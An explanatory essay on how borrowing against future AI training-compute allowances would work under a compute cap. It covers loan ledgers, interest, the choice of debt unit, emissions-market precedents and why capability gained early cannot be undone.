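# Borrowing Against Future AI Training Allowances, and the Risk That the Regime Ends Before Repayment

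## Compute caps and the case for letting developers borrow

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) reports that the largest training runs were approaching 10²⁷ FLOP in January 2026. Compute has become a common basis for AI regulation because more training compute generally produces a more capable model, and because regulators can count operations more easily than they can judge capabilities.

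Most existing rules use training compute as a threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal and technical overview, describes thresholds as a way to pick out potentially high-risk models for further scrutiny. A developer that crosses a threshold takes on extra duties but may keep training. A compute cap is a stricter rule that legally limits the training compute that one developer, or all developers together, may use in a set period such as a year. A developer's allowance is the part of the cap it may use in that period. The regime is the law or agreement that sets the cap, together with the bodies that enforce it.

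A regime could hold every developer to its allowance in every period, or it could permit trading, banking, or borrowing. Trading moves an allowance from one developer to another within the same period. Banking saves an unused allowance for a later period. Borrowing lets a developer use part of a future allowance now and give up that amount later, possibly with interest. The amount a developer still has to give up is its compute debt.

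Holiday leave works in much the same way. An employee with 25 days a year might swap days with a colleague, carry five unused days into next year, or take five of next year's days now and have only 20 next year. The employee who takes days early owes them to the employer. The employer cannot take back the holiday once it has been used, the employee may resist the shorter allowance next year, and if the firm closes before the days are repaid, the debt probably ends too.

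The effect on the industry's total also differs. Suppose two developers, A and B, each have an allowance of 10 units a year, and A wants to do a 15-unit training run. B uses all of its allowance that it doesn't sell to A.

| Rule | A, year 1 | A, year 2 | Both, year 1 | Both, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flexibility | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| A buys 5 units from B | 15 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| A banks 5 units | 5 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
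| A borrows 5 units | 15 | 5 | 25 | 15 |

Each row totals 40 units over the two years. Banking and borrowing both push one year above the cap of 20, but a developer that banks has already used less than the cap by the time it goes over, while one that borrows goes over first and has only promised to use less later.

### Proposals for caps and permits

No country caps training compute as of December 2026. Several authors have outlined limits on compute, but they differ a good deal on what to limit.

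The closest proposal to the cap described above is a system of tradable permits in Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published on the World Economic Forum's website in February 2026. A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them in a given period. Developers would hold permits denominated in units of compute and could sell them. Independent evaluators would rate each developer's safeguards, and a risk multiplier based on their findings would raise or lower the number of permits the developer needs per unit of compute. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the scheme. Christoph warns that the comparison with carbon has limits, because "compute is not harm", and expects problems with developers splitting their workloads to stay below the threshold.

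Bornstein and Bedi propose an annual limit that covers only inference, the running of finished models for users. They exempt training because they fear that a blanket cap on development would be harsh, unrealistic and damaging to research. Their aims also differ. They want to reduce energy use and give small companies a better chance. Each company would receive free "AI Allowances" equal to its output in FLOP, multiplied by a benchmark for energy per operation and an adjustment factor. It could sell allowances it did not need or bank them for later years. Because a company's allocation rises with its output, the scheme is closer to an efficiency standard than to a fixed ceiling.

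Bornstein and Bedi also model how a company would respond. It chooses a number of operations, x, to balance a loss in performance, 1/xᵏ, which shrinks as x grows, against a running cost of a per operation. Without allowances, the best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If allowances trade at a price b per operation, every operation costs the company b more, because it must either buy an allowance or give up the chance to sell one. The best choice then falls to x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, for instance, the company does half as much computation. The model covers a single year, so it leaves out banking and cannot show when a company would want to borrow.

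A third approach limits hardware. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. Under Plan A, the course it recommends, participating countries cap their combined production of robots and computing hardware at fourfold growth a year. The American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, according to passages quoted in *plan a by ai 2040*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. By then permits are the main constraint on building more and cost around $200,000 per robot, which the commentary considers too low given Plan A's other assumptions. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) explain that governments auction the permits, companies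 trade them freely, and the public receives the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". They treat this as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that pays for a basic income. Training is controlled separately, through a ceiling on capabilities that the two governments raise together, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains. A developer with a spare hardware permit would therefore still have no right to train a model above that ceiling.

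The newest and simplest proposal is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026), from the AI Futures Project. It suggests limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, which it defines to include experiments, data generation and the training of more capable models. Larsen and Dean put this share at 64% in their illustrative breakdown of an unrestricted company. They would cap it at 15% from January 2027, and roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration in which AI systems take over AI research, by one year. An earlier post from the same organisation, *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), suggested that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research with published results, which would leave at most 5% for capabilities research.

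Unlike a cap on an amount, a cap on the share of computing capacity used for capabilities research lets that research grow as a company adds chips. A company that quadrupled its stock of chips and then kept to 15% would devote the equivalent of 60% of its original capacity to capabilities research, almost as much as the unrestricted company in the example. Anyone adding borrowing to such a rule would first have to specify whether the borrower owes percentage points or operations.

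None of these designs includes borrowing. Christoph mentions neither borrowing nor banking. Bornstein and Bedi allow only banking, and the one loan they discuss is money for developing a model. The descriptions of Plan A's permits cover auctions, trade and the dividend, but not borrowing. Larsen and Dean propose logging, classifying, disclosing and auditing a company's compute, with no account in which the company could run a deficit against a later period. No AI law appears to contain a borrowing rule either. The following discussion of compute loans therefore relies partly on inference from how training and permit markets work, and partly on comparison with older kinds of regulation.

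### The political position in late 2026

Any cap would need a government willing to impose it, and in September 2026 President Trump made clear that he was not willing. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the AI industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Trump replied the next day. He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics, and said that he wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). A day later he went further and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

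Congress offered no other route at that point. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described it as divided and inactive on AI, and thought major safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident. That judgement predates the November midterm elections, so it is a poor guide to what the next Congress will do. Daniel Kokotajlo and his five co-authors knew from the start that they were writing Plan A for a reluctant audience. He told Axios, in *First look*, that it was still worth recommending what would actually be good.

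The proposals of November 2026 start with the companies instead. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) asks developers to report regularly how they use their compute and to let outside auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly every restriction on AI research depends on such reporting, because a developer can evade almost any of them by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Loans of compute depend on it too, because a regulator must know how much a developer used last year to tell whether it is repaying this year. In the fuller version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on the proposal's own website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a public disclosure every two weeks. It would first appear in the safety framework that each company publishes under SB 53, a Californian AI law, and later move to a channel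 with real legal liability. Companies could then build the necessary bookkeeping before any cap exists.

### Why a regulator might allow borrowing

If a cap did come into force, developers would soon ask for some flexibility, and they would have reasonable grounds.

Large training runs are hard to divide, because once a developer settles on the size of a model, it needs enough compute to finish training. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025), an article about auctions for computing time, notes that some buyers might care very much about an uninterrupted stretch, while others would accept a break if someone else needed the data centre urgently. A developer can save a partly trained model in December and resume in January, drawing on two years' allowances without borrowing, but it finishes the model later. The case for a loan is strong when a delay of several months is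 expensive, and weak when training would have continued past the new year anyway.

Short periods make the problem worse. Suppose a regulator applied the 15% cap separately to each fortnightly report. A company that spent 40% of its compute on capabilities research during a three-month run would break the rule, even if it kept to under 7% for the other nine months and so averaged 15% over the year. Banking would be enough if the run came at the end of the year, but the company would have to borrow if it came at the start. A regulator could also lengthen the period, but a three-year allowance is a kind of loan, because it lets a developer use everything in the first year without interest or permission.

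Schedules also slip, since chips arrive late and data centres wait for power. A run delayed from December to January leaves one year's allowance unused and takes up allowance planned for other runs the next year. Banking solves this problem if the regime allows it, but it helps less when a run fails. Hardware faults, corrupted data or unstable training can force a developer to go back to an earlier saved version or start again, and if the cap is on operations, the wasted ones still count. A developer with a large reserve could absorb the loss, but a new entrant that has had no time to build one would have to abandon the project or wait for the next period. The regulator might exempt failed runs, but developers would then have a reason to describe disappointing runs as failures, and they often learn something even from runs that do fail.

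Borrowing could also reduce waste. A developer may reach the autumn with too little allowance left for the run it wants, and use the rest on work of little value rather than lose it. Trading would help if there were many buyers and sellers, but frontier AI has only a few, and a company with spare allowance may prefer to let it lapse rather than help a rival build a better model. A developer can borrow from its own future allowance without a competitor's consent. Borrowing might even let a regulator set a tighter cap, because developers could more easily accept a low limit if they could exceed it in an emergency.

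These are good arguments for small loans. They would also support large ones if repayment restored the position that the cap was meant to protect, but that is doubtful. A borrower can train less next year, but it keeps the model it trained early and whatever it has built or learned with that model. Its incentive to repay is also weak, because it gets the whole benefit first and may later prefer to pay a penalty or lobby for easier terms rather than give up a training run.

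The regime may also collapse before the debt is due. AI rules have tended to be short-lived so far, and Larsen and Dean offer their own cap as a way to gain a year to set up something more durable. According to Astral Codex Ten, the biggest risk of going too slowly in Plan A is that the deal falls apart. Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction out of concern that idle chips would then be free for a race. A compute loan adds another problem, since a developer that expects the cap to disappear has reason to borrow as much as it can while there is still a lender.

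## How a compute loan is recorded, priced and repaid

The regulator makes a compute loan by raising a developer's limit for this year and lowering it for a later one. No one has to hand over chips or money. The regulator keeps a ledger with an account for each developer. Each account shows the developer's allowance for every year, the operations it has used and any compute debt.

Suppose a developer has an allowance of 100 units in year 1. If a unit is 10²⁵ FLOP, the allowance is 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training runs at the start of 2026. The allowance doubles every year, to 200 in year 2 and 400 in year 3, and the developer uses each year's allowance on a single run. It wants to train with 160 units in year 1, so it asks to borrow 60 for a year at 20% interest.

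### From application to repayment

In its application, the developer gives the size and start date of the training run and the year whose allowance will repay the loan. The regulator checks what the developer already owes and whether its past compute reports were accurate.

A compute regulator has to decide on a loan before training starts. Carbon regulators can decide later, because companies account for their emissions afterwards. Under South Korea's *Act on the Allocation and Trading of Greenhouse-Gas Emission Permits*, translated by KLRI, companies have three months from the end of the year to report their emissions. They then have until the end of August to surrender permits, according to ICAP's *Compare ETS*, an online guide to emissions trading systems. A company that finds it has emitted too much can borrow at that point to cover the excess. A compute regulator on the same timetable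 would receive loan applications for models that had already been trained.

If the regulator approves the loan, the ledger changes as follows.

| Step | Allowance left this year | Compute debt |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 begins | 100 | 0 |
| Regulator approves the loan | 160 | 60 |
| Developer trains with 160 units | 0 | 60 |
| Regulator adds 20% interest | 0 | 72 |
| Year 2 begins | 200 | 72 |
| Developer repays 72 units | 128 | 0 |
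| Developer trains with 128 units | 0 | 0 |

If the developer used less than it borrowed, the regulator could cancel the unused part of the loan. It could follow the run through the fortnightly disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose. If the run failed after 130 units and the developer abandoned it, the debt would be 30 units plus interest.

If developers can trade allowances, a bigger problem arises, because the borrower could sell its whole year 2 allowance before the debt fell due and leave the regulator with nothing to deduct. The Waxman-Markey bill, a US carbon trading plan that passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but never became law, addressed this. A company borrowing at interest had to already own the future permit and use it up immediately (U.S. Congress, 2009). The regulator would also run a public tracking system, and no sale of a permit would take effect until the regulator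 had recorded it.

A compute regulator could likewise deduct the 72 units from the developer's year 2 account on the day it made the loan. The developer could then sell no more than the remaining 128 units, and it would not have to do anything more to repay. The deduction would not physically stop the developer from training with 200 units in year 2, but that would break the cap, and the regulator would have to detect and punish it like any other excess.

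The developer may also ask to roll the loan over. If the regulator agrees, it gives back the 72 units for year 2, adds another 20% and records a debt of 86.4 units against year 3. A developer could get the same result by repaying the 72 units and taking out a new loan of 72 on the same day, so any rule against rollovers therefore has to cover new loans too.

Without the loan, the developer would have used 300 units over the two years. If it borrows and repays, it uses 160 units in the first year and 128 in the second, for a total of 288, which is 12 fewer because of the interest. If it never repays, it uses 160 and then 200, for a total of 360. Total use across all years therefore stays within the cumulative cap only if the borrower repays.

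Interest gives the regulator a small reserve against losses. At a 20% rate, the interest on five repaid loans covers the loss of a sixth loan of the same size. The reserve can absorb a few defaults at different times, but not a collapse of the regime, because all the outstanding loans would fail together. A developer that expects a collapse will worry less about the interest rate, because it does not expect to repay the loan.

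### How far the loan moves progress

Algorithms improve over time, as hardware does. If they become three times as efficient every year, a run of 128 units in year 2 achieves as much as a run of 384 units would have in year 1. The adjusted figure, 384 units, is the run's effective compute. Without the loan, the developer would have trained with 200 units in year 2, an effective compute of 600 units.

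The allowance doubles and efficiency triples each year, so effective compute grows sixfold a year. If progress is smooth, making a run m times larger is worth 12 × ln(m)/ln(6) months of progress. The loan makes the year 1 run 1.6 times larger, which brings progress forward by 3.1 months. Repayment makes the year 2 run 1.56 times smaller, which sets progress back by 3.0 months. The gain and the setback would be equal at an interest rate of 25%.

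The loan delays the developer compared with what it could have done in year 2 without borrowing, but does not return it to an earlier level. Its year 2 run uses a fifth fewer operations than its year 1 run, but has 2.4 times the effective compute and should produce a stronger model. Someone checking only the number of operations would miss this improvement.

The debt also becomes easier to repay as the allowance grows. The 60 units are 60% of the year 1 allowance, but the 72 units due a year later are only 36% of the year 2 allowance. If the allowance grows by a factor of g each year and the interest rate is i, the debt's share of the allowance is multiplied by (1 + i)/g each year. If the allowance doubles each year, the share stays constant only at an interest rate of 100%.

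If a developer keeps rolling over the loan at 20%, its debt falls as a share of the allowance, to 21.6% in year 3, 13% in year 4 and under 8% in year 5. Repaying in year 5 would delay its progress by about 16 days, compared with the three months it gained at the start.

This result depends on a growing cap. If the allowance stayed at 100, repayment would leave the developer with 28 units in year 2, or 84 in year 1 terms, so its second model would probably be weaker than its first. With only algorithms improving, the loan would bring progress forward by five months and repayment would set it back by fourteen. A developer facing a flat cap would therefore have good reason to hesitate to borrow, at least if it expected the regulator to enforce repayment.

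### How realistic are the growth rates?

Doubling is slow by industry standards. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites Epoch AI research showing that the training compute of frontier models had grown about four- to fivefold a year over the previous decade. For the compute used in all AI work, including running models for users, Kumar and Manning forecast growth of about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold annual growth in training compute in their data from 2017 to 2023 and the 3.4-fold annual growth given by a separate model of chip production, chip efficiency and spending. They gave the second figure three times the weight of the first, a choice they describe as subjective.

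The cap in the example would therefore hold developers well below their recent trend. A looser cap would make the loan easier to repay. If a developer's training allowance grew fourfold a year, the rate at which Plan A would let hardware production grow, the 72 units would be 18% of the year 2 allowance. Interest would then have to be 300% to keep the debt at a constant share of the allowance.

The figure for algorithms is less certain, because researchers have to infer it by comparing how much compute different models needed to reach the same performance. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved roughly every eight months, an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and the rate may have changed since. The example is not very sensitive to this figure. If efficiency only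 doubled each year, the loan would bring progress forward by about four months, and if it rose fivefold, by about two and a half. The number of operations owed and its share of the allowance would be the same in each case.

### Choosing the unit of debt

So far the debt has been a fixed number of operations. The regulator could instead define the debt as a share of the allowance or as an amount of effective compute. With the same 60 units borrowed and 20% interest, the three definitions give very different results in year 2.

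| Debt fixed in | Units owed | Year 2 run | Year 2 run in year 1 terms | Units used over two years | Delay in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 72 | 128 | 384 | 288 | 3.0 months |
| Share of allowance | 144 | 56 | 168 | 216 | 8.5 months |
| Effective compute | 24 | 176 | 528 | 336 | 0.9 months |

Recording the loan in effective compute is the most generous option for the borrower, though it seems the natural choice because it is closer to what the regulator cares about. The developer owes 72 units in year 1 terms, but each operation in year 2 does the work of three in year 1, so it gives up only 24 units of its year 2 allowance. Even after repaying in full with interest, the developer has used 336 units over the two years, when its allowances totalled 300.

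It is also the hardest unit to audit. A regulator can count operations, but it would have to estimate how much a developer's algorithms had improved, and most of the evidence would be inside the company. The borrower would want a high estimate, because persuading the regulator that its efficiency had risen fourfold rather than threefold would cut its debt from 24 units to 18.

A debt fixed as a share of the allowance is much harsher than one fixed in operations. The developer borrowed 60% of one year's allowance and owes 72% of the next year's allowance, which is twice as large. Even with no interest, it would owe 120 units, the same as a debt fixed in operations at 100% interest, and repayment would delay its progress by about six months.

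The main advantage of recording a debt as a share is that it keeps its meaning as the industry grows. A debt recorded in operations becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of the compute developers use. Kumar and Manning found a similar pattern for regulatory thresholds. About 30 publicly available models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025, and Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. If the threshold instead covered models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

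Recording debts as shares also works better when the cap changes. If the regulator cut the year 2 allowance from 200 units to 50 after an accident, a developer owing 72 units could not repay that year even if it stopped training. A developer owing 72% of its allowance would give up 36 units and keep 14. A developer whose debt is recorded in operations also has an extra reason to lobby for a looser cap, because the debt becomes a smaller part of its allowance if the allowance grows faster.

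For a one-year loan, though, a regulator that knows next year's cap can get almost any result it wants from a debt in operations by setting the right interest rate. Such a debt is also easier to record and check than one in shares. The case for shares is stronger when loans last longer or the cap is likely to change.

### Borrowing terms in emissions markets

Emissions markets are the closest practical precedent for these choices. Quemin and Trotignon (2019) note in *Emissions trading with rolling horizons* that most systems let companies bank permits, but that regulators often restrict or prohibit borrowing.

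| Scheme | Limit on borrowing | Interest | Longest loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2015–2017 | 20% of the year's obligation | None listed | Within the phase |
| South Korea, 2018 and 2021 | 15% of the year's obligation | None listed | Within the phase |
| South Korea, 2026 | 30% of the year's obligation | None listed | Within the phase |
| Lieberman-Warner bill | 15% of the year's obligation | 10% a year | Five years |
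| Waxman-Markey bill, next year's permits | None | None | One year |
| Waxman-Markey bill, permits up to five years ahead | 15% of the year's emissions | 8% a year, paid in advance | Five years |

South Korea's system started in 2015 and runs in phases of three or five years. ICAP explains that a company can borrow only from later years of the same phase. The company therefore has to settle its account in the last year of the phase, when there is no later year to borrow from.

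Since 2019, past borrowing has also reduced what a company may borrow next, so a company can borrow heavily in one bad year but will find it difficult to do so repeatedly. Apart from an adjustment for the company's emissions, the new limit is the previous year's limit minus half the share the company borrowed that year. A company that borrows the full 30% in 2026 can borrow 15% in 2027, 7.5% in 2028 and 3.75% in 2029 if it borrows up to the limit each year. One that borrows 10% in 2026 can still borrow 25% in 2027.

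The American bills relied more on interest. The Lieberman-Warner bill, a Senate plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions every year from 2012 to 2050, also failed to become law. A committee of the U.S. Congress explained in May 2008 that a company could borrow permits from up to five years ahead to cover up to 15% of its obligation. It would owe 10% simple interest a year. The committee wanted borrowers to "make the atmosphere whole" by cutting emissions more deeply later.

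The bill also provided for a loan to the whole market. If permit prices threatened serious economic harm, a new board could raise the following year's supply of permits by up to 5%. It would then have to reduce supply in later years so that the cumulative total returned to its planned level within 15 years. A compute regulator could do something similar if, for example, a chip shortage had delayed everyone's runs. This would not give any single developer a lead, but no particular developer would owe the debt, and those that entered the market later would help repay a loan that had never benefited them.

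Waxman-Markey had looser rules for short loans. A company could use the next year's permits without limit or interest, which in effect gave it two years to balance its account. Later permits, up to five years ahead, carried interest of 8% a year, due in permits when the company took out the loan. A company borrowing 100 permits from three years ahead would therefore have to hand over another 24 at once. Some regimes also treated a missed target much like a forced loan. Under the Kyoto Protocol, for example, a country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, with a 30% surcharge.

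All these terms assume a cap that falls or changes slowly. Under Lieberman-Warner, the number of permits would have fallen by 106 million a year from 5,775 million in 2012. Suppose a power company's supply of permits shrank at the same rate, and it borrowed 15% of its 2012 supply for five years. With interest, the debt in 2017 would be almost 25% of its supply for that year. An AI developer that borrowed on the same terms against an allowance that doubled every year would owe 0.7% of its allowance after five years. The terms would therefore give the developer far less reason to repay early than they would give the power company.

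Under Waxman-Markey's interest-free borrowing, a developer could use its own 100 units in year 1 plus all 200 from year 2. It could then use year 3's 400 units in year 2, year 4's 800 in year 3, and so on. It would train at triple its allowance in year 1 and double its allowance every year after that, without ever paying interest or cutting back. Under a slowly falling emissions cap, the same borrowing gives a company one year of extra permits and then slightly fewer each year than if it had never borrowed.

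### What limits, interest and short loans achieve

A borrowing limit controls how far ahead a developer can get. The emissions rules mostly set it as a share of everything the company must account for, including the part it borrows. By that measure, the loan in the example is 37.5% (60 out of 160 units) and would exceed even South Korea's current limit. A 15% limit would let the developer train with about 118 units in year 1 and bring progress forward by about a month. A 30% limit would allow about 143 units and bring progress forward by nearly two and a half months.

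Limits on each developer's borrowing do not prevent a surge across the industry. If every developer borrowed 60% of its allowance in the same year, total training compute would rise by 60%, so the regulator would also need a limit on total lending. It would also have to decide how borrowing combines with trade, because a developer that bought a rival's allowance and then borrowed 30% against the larger amount could do a much bigger training run than the regulator intended.

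Research on pollution permits offers some support for partial limits. UNSW BusinessThink's *The hidden risks of ‘flexible’ emission permits in climate policy* describes a study led by Xingyu Fu of UNSW Business School in Australia. The study found that neither full freedom to move permits between periods nor a complete ban is generally best for society. Flexibility lets companies smooth their production, but it can concentrate pollution in a period when nature cannot absorb it. Limiting transfers, or reducing a permit's value when a company moves it, can work better than either extreme. Fu recommends less flexibility where the damage is severe or the market is volatile.

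Both conditions could easily apply to frontier AI. But the comparison with pollution is loose, because a river or the air can recover between periods of heavy pollution, while a model remains available after training ends. This suggests that limits on compute loans should be tighter than the pollution research alone implies.

Interest discourages casual borrowing. Under the American bills, companies would have paid interest in permits, whose price they could expect to rise, so loans would have cost more in money than the stated rates suggest. Quemin and Trotignon found that prices for future delivery in the European Union's carbon market implied average annual increases of 2.4% to 4.1% from 2008 to 2017. If American permits had risen by 3% a year, a one-year loan under Lieberman-Warner would have cost the equivalent of about 13% in money, and a two-year loan under Waxman-Markey about 12%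 a year. Few companies would have borrowed at those rates just to delay a cost, though some would have if they were very short of permits or expected the price to fall.

For compute, even a 20% interest rate may not deter borrowing. If the cap doubled each year and the value of a unit halved as a result, a developer who borrowed 60 units would repay 72 a year later, but those 72 would be worth only 36 units at the time of the loan. The regulator should therefore start from the growth of the cap when it sets the rate, because interest rates in money or carbon markets are a poor guide.

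The timing of the interest also matters. If the regulator collected the 20% in advance, as under Waxman-Markey, the developer would borrow 75 units, hand back 15 at once and train with the same 160. In year 2 it would have 125 units, three fewer than if the interest were due at the end. But if the regulator limited the loan to 60 units, the developer would hand back 12 and could train with only 148. Collecting interest in advance makes the early run smaller only when the loan also has a firm limit. Its clear advantage is that the regulator receives the interest while the regime is still in force.

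Short loans fall due before the allowance has grown so much that the debt is negligible. They also give the regulator an early sign of trouble, since a developer that struggles to repay after one year will probably struggle after three. Finally, they are more likely to fall due within the period a company plans for, and a company gives no weight to debts due after that. Quemin and Trotignon could explain how European companies banked permits by assuming that they looked only about twelve years ahead, with a discount rate of 3%. AI developers probably look much less far ahead, so the managers who take out even a five-year loan might ignore the repayment.

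A short loan term achieves little if the developer can borrow again, but South Korea's formula would help. Suppose the regulator set a limit of 37.5% in year 1 and the developer used all of it. In year 2 the limit would fall to 18.75%. After repaying 72 units, the developer would have 128 left and could borrow only about 30 more, so it could not replace the old debt with a new one of the same size.

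The drawback of a short loan is that the whole repayment falls on a single run. A developer that must give up 72 of 200 units may have to abandon the model it had planned for year 2, and will press the regulator for an extension. Instalments would ease this problem. If the developer repaid 36 units in year 2, it would have 164 left for training. It would then owe 43.2 in year 3, which would leave about 357. The second instalment would be less than 11% of that year's allowance, so it would be easier to meet, but the regulator would have to wait another year for it.

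## Why the capability gained cannot be handed back

Repayment makes the borrower's next training run smaller, but the model from the earlier run still exists. Frontier capability is the highest level that any model has reached so far. If C(t) is the capability of the best model from year t, the frontier in year t is the maximum of C(1) through C(t). A weaker model that comes later does not lower this maximum, so the frontier cannot fall while anyone keeps a copy of the best model.

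The table shows the frontier of the developer that borrows 60 units to train with 160, using effective compute in year 1 units as a rough measure of capability.

| Case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loan | 100 | 600 | 3,600 |
| Loan, repaid in year 2 | 160 | 384 | 3,600 |
| Loan, then the regime collapses | 160 | No legal limit | No legal limit |

The developer keeps the 160-unit model whether or not it repays. Repaying means training a somewhat smaller successor. If the regime collapses first, the developer owes nothing and can make its next run as large as its chips allow.

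Because the developer trains one model a year, a repaid loan changes when capability arrives in only two ranges. Levels between 100 and 160 arrive a year early, and levels between 384 and 600 arrive a year late. If progress were smooth, each shift would be about three months, as calculated earlier.

Under a flat cap, the year 2 model would be weaker than the first, so the developer's frontier would stay at 160. Repayment would keep the frontier well below the 300 the developer could have reached without the loan, but would not lower it below the level the developer had borrowed to reach.

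Repayment by one developer does not slow its rivals. Suppose a rival has the same allowances and equally good algorithms, and never borrows. It trains with 200 units in year 2 and reaches 600 whether or not the borrower repays. The loan has then raised the industry's frontier in year 1. Repayment takes away the borrower's lead, which may be a fair penalty, but it does not delay the frontier in year 2, so the public gets no extra time.

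### What the extra run leaves behind

A regulator that wanted to undo the 160-unit run would have to deal with more than the model itself.

| What remains | How reversible it is |
|---|---|
| The developer's copy of the weights | Reversible if the developer deletes every copy and someone can check |
| Customers' access to the model | Easily reversible while the model runs on servers the developer controls |
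| Weights released to the public | Irreversible in practice once people have downloaded them |
| Other models trained on its outputs | Reversible only by finding and deleting each one |
| Algorithmic findings | Irreversible, because staff remember them |
| Data generated with the model | Partly reversible if the developer has recorded where its data came from |
| Revenue and market position | A fine can take the money, but customers and new staff may stay |

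A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) explains that anyone who obtains them can largely reproduce the model's capabilities without repeating the training. The weights are the easiest item for a regulator to identify, but deleting them would not affect what the developer or its customers had already made with the model.

Some of the benefit also goes to companies that never borrowed. Rivals can train their own models on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, and thinks much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. An American developer that borrowed to train a stronger model early would probably help its Chinese competitors improve early as well, even though they would owe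 the American regulator nothing.

Generated data could make repayment less of a setback for the borrower. The AI Futures Project warns that companies facing a pause might generate and save large amounts of training data beforehand. A borrower could do this with its 160-unit model and then use the data in its smaller year 2 run. Larsen and Dean's definition of capabilities research would include the compute spent generating the data, but a cap on training runs alone would not.

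### How the gain can grow while the debt stays fixed

The borrower owes 72 units in year 2 whatever it does with the extra model in the meantime. It could use the model only to answer customers' questions, or it could use it to help develop the next model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, describes a possible feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research and the research produces more capable AI. People still set the priorities and judge the results, and the institute sees reasons why progress could slow as well as speed up.

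The most detailed published internal figures are in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter, a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic accepts that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

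It also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Results like this are hard to apply to frontier research. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) warned in July that AI systems might do well on textbook problems without being able to improve highly optimised frontier algorithms.

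Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold rise in code means for research (Kwa, 2026). Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI has not sped up anything else. A standard economic formula then gives a gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8-fold. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5-fold, but the gain could be less than twofold if much of the new code is long-winded or barely useful.

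The pace of research rises by less than researchers' productivity, because experiments also need compute. Kwa cites a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace depends on productivity to the power 0.55 and on compute to the power 0.45, so a 2.8-fold gain in productivity makes research only about 1.8 times as fast. If the cap covers experiments as well as final training runs, the same formula suggests that a borrower that gave up 36% of its compute in repayment would slow its research by about 18%, other things being equal.

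For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

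These figures are uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Still, the assessment is better evidence than counts of code because it measures how fast the models improved.

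Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, draws a stronger conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

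By a rough calculation, using the 160-unit model for research could cut the borrower's setback from repayment to 1.9 months, instead of 3.0. If Anthropic's pace rose 1.9-fold and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made research about 1.7 times as fast. If each year of model progress has this effect on algorithmic research, the 160-unit model, which is about three months ahead of the 100-unit model, would make the borrower's research about 15% faster. Over a year, the borrower's algorithms would become 3.5 times as efficient instead of three times, and its 128-unit run would have an effective compute of about 450 instead of 384. If a year of model progress made research only 1.4 times as fast, the setback would be 2.3 months.

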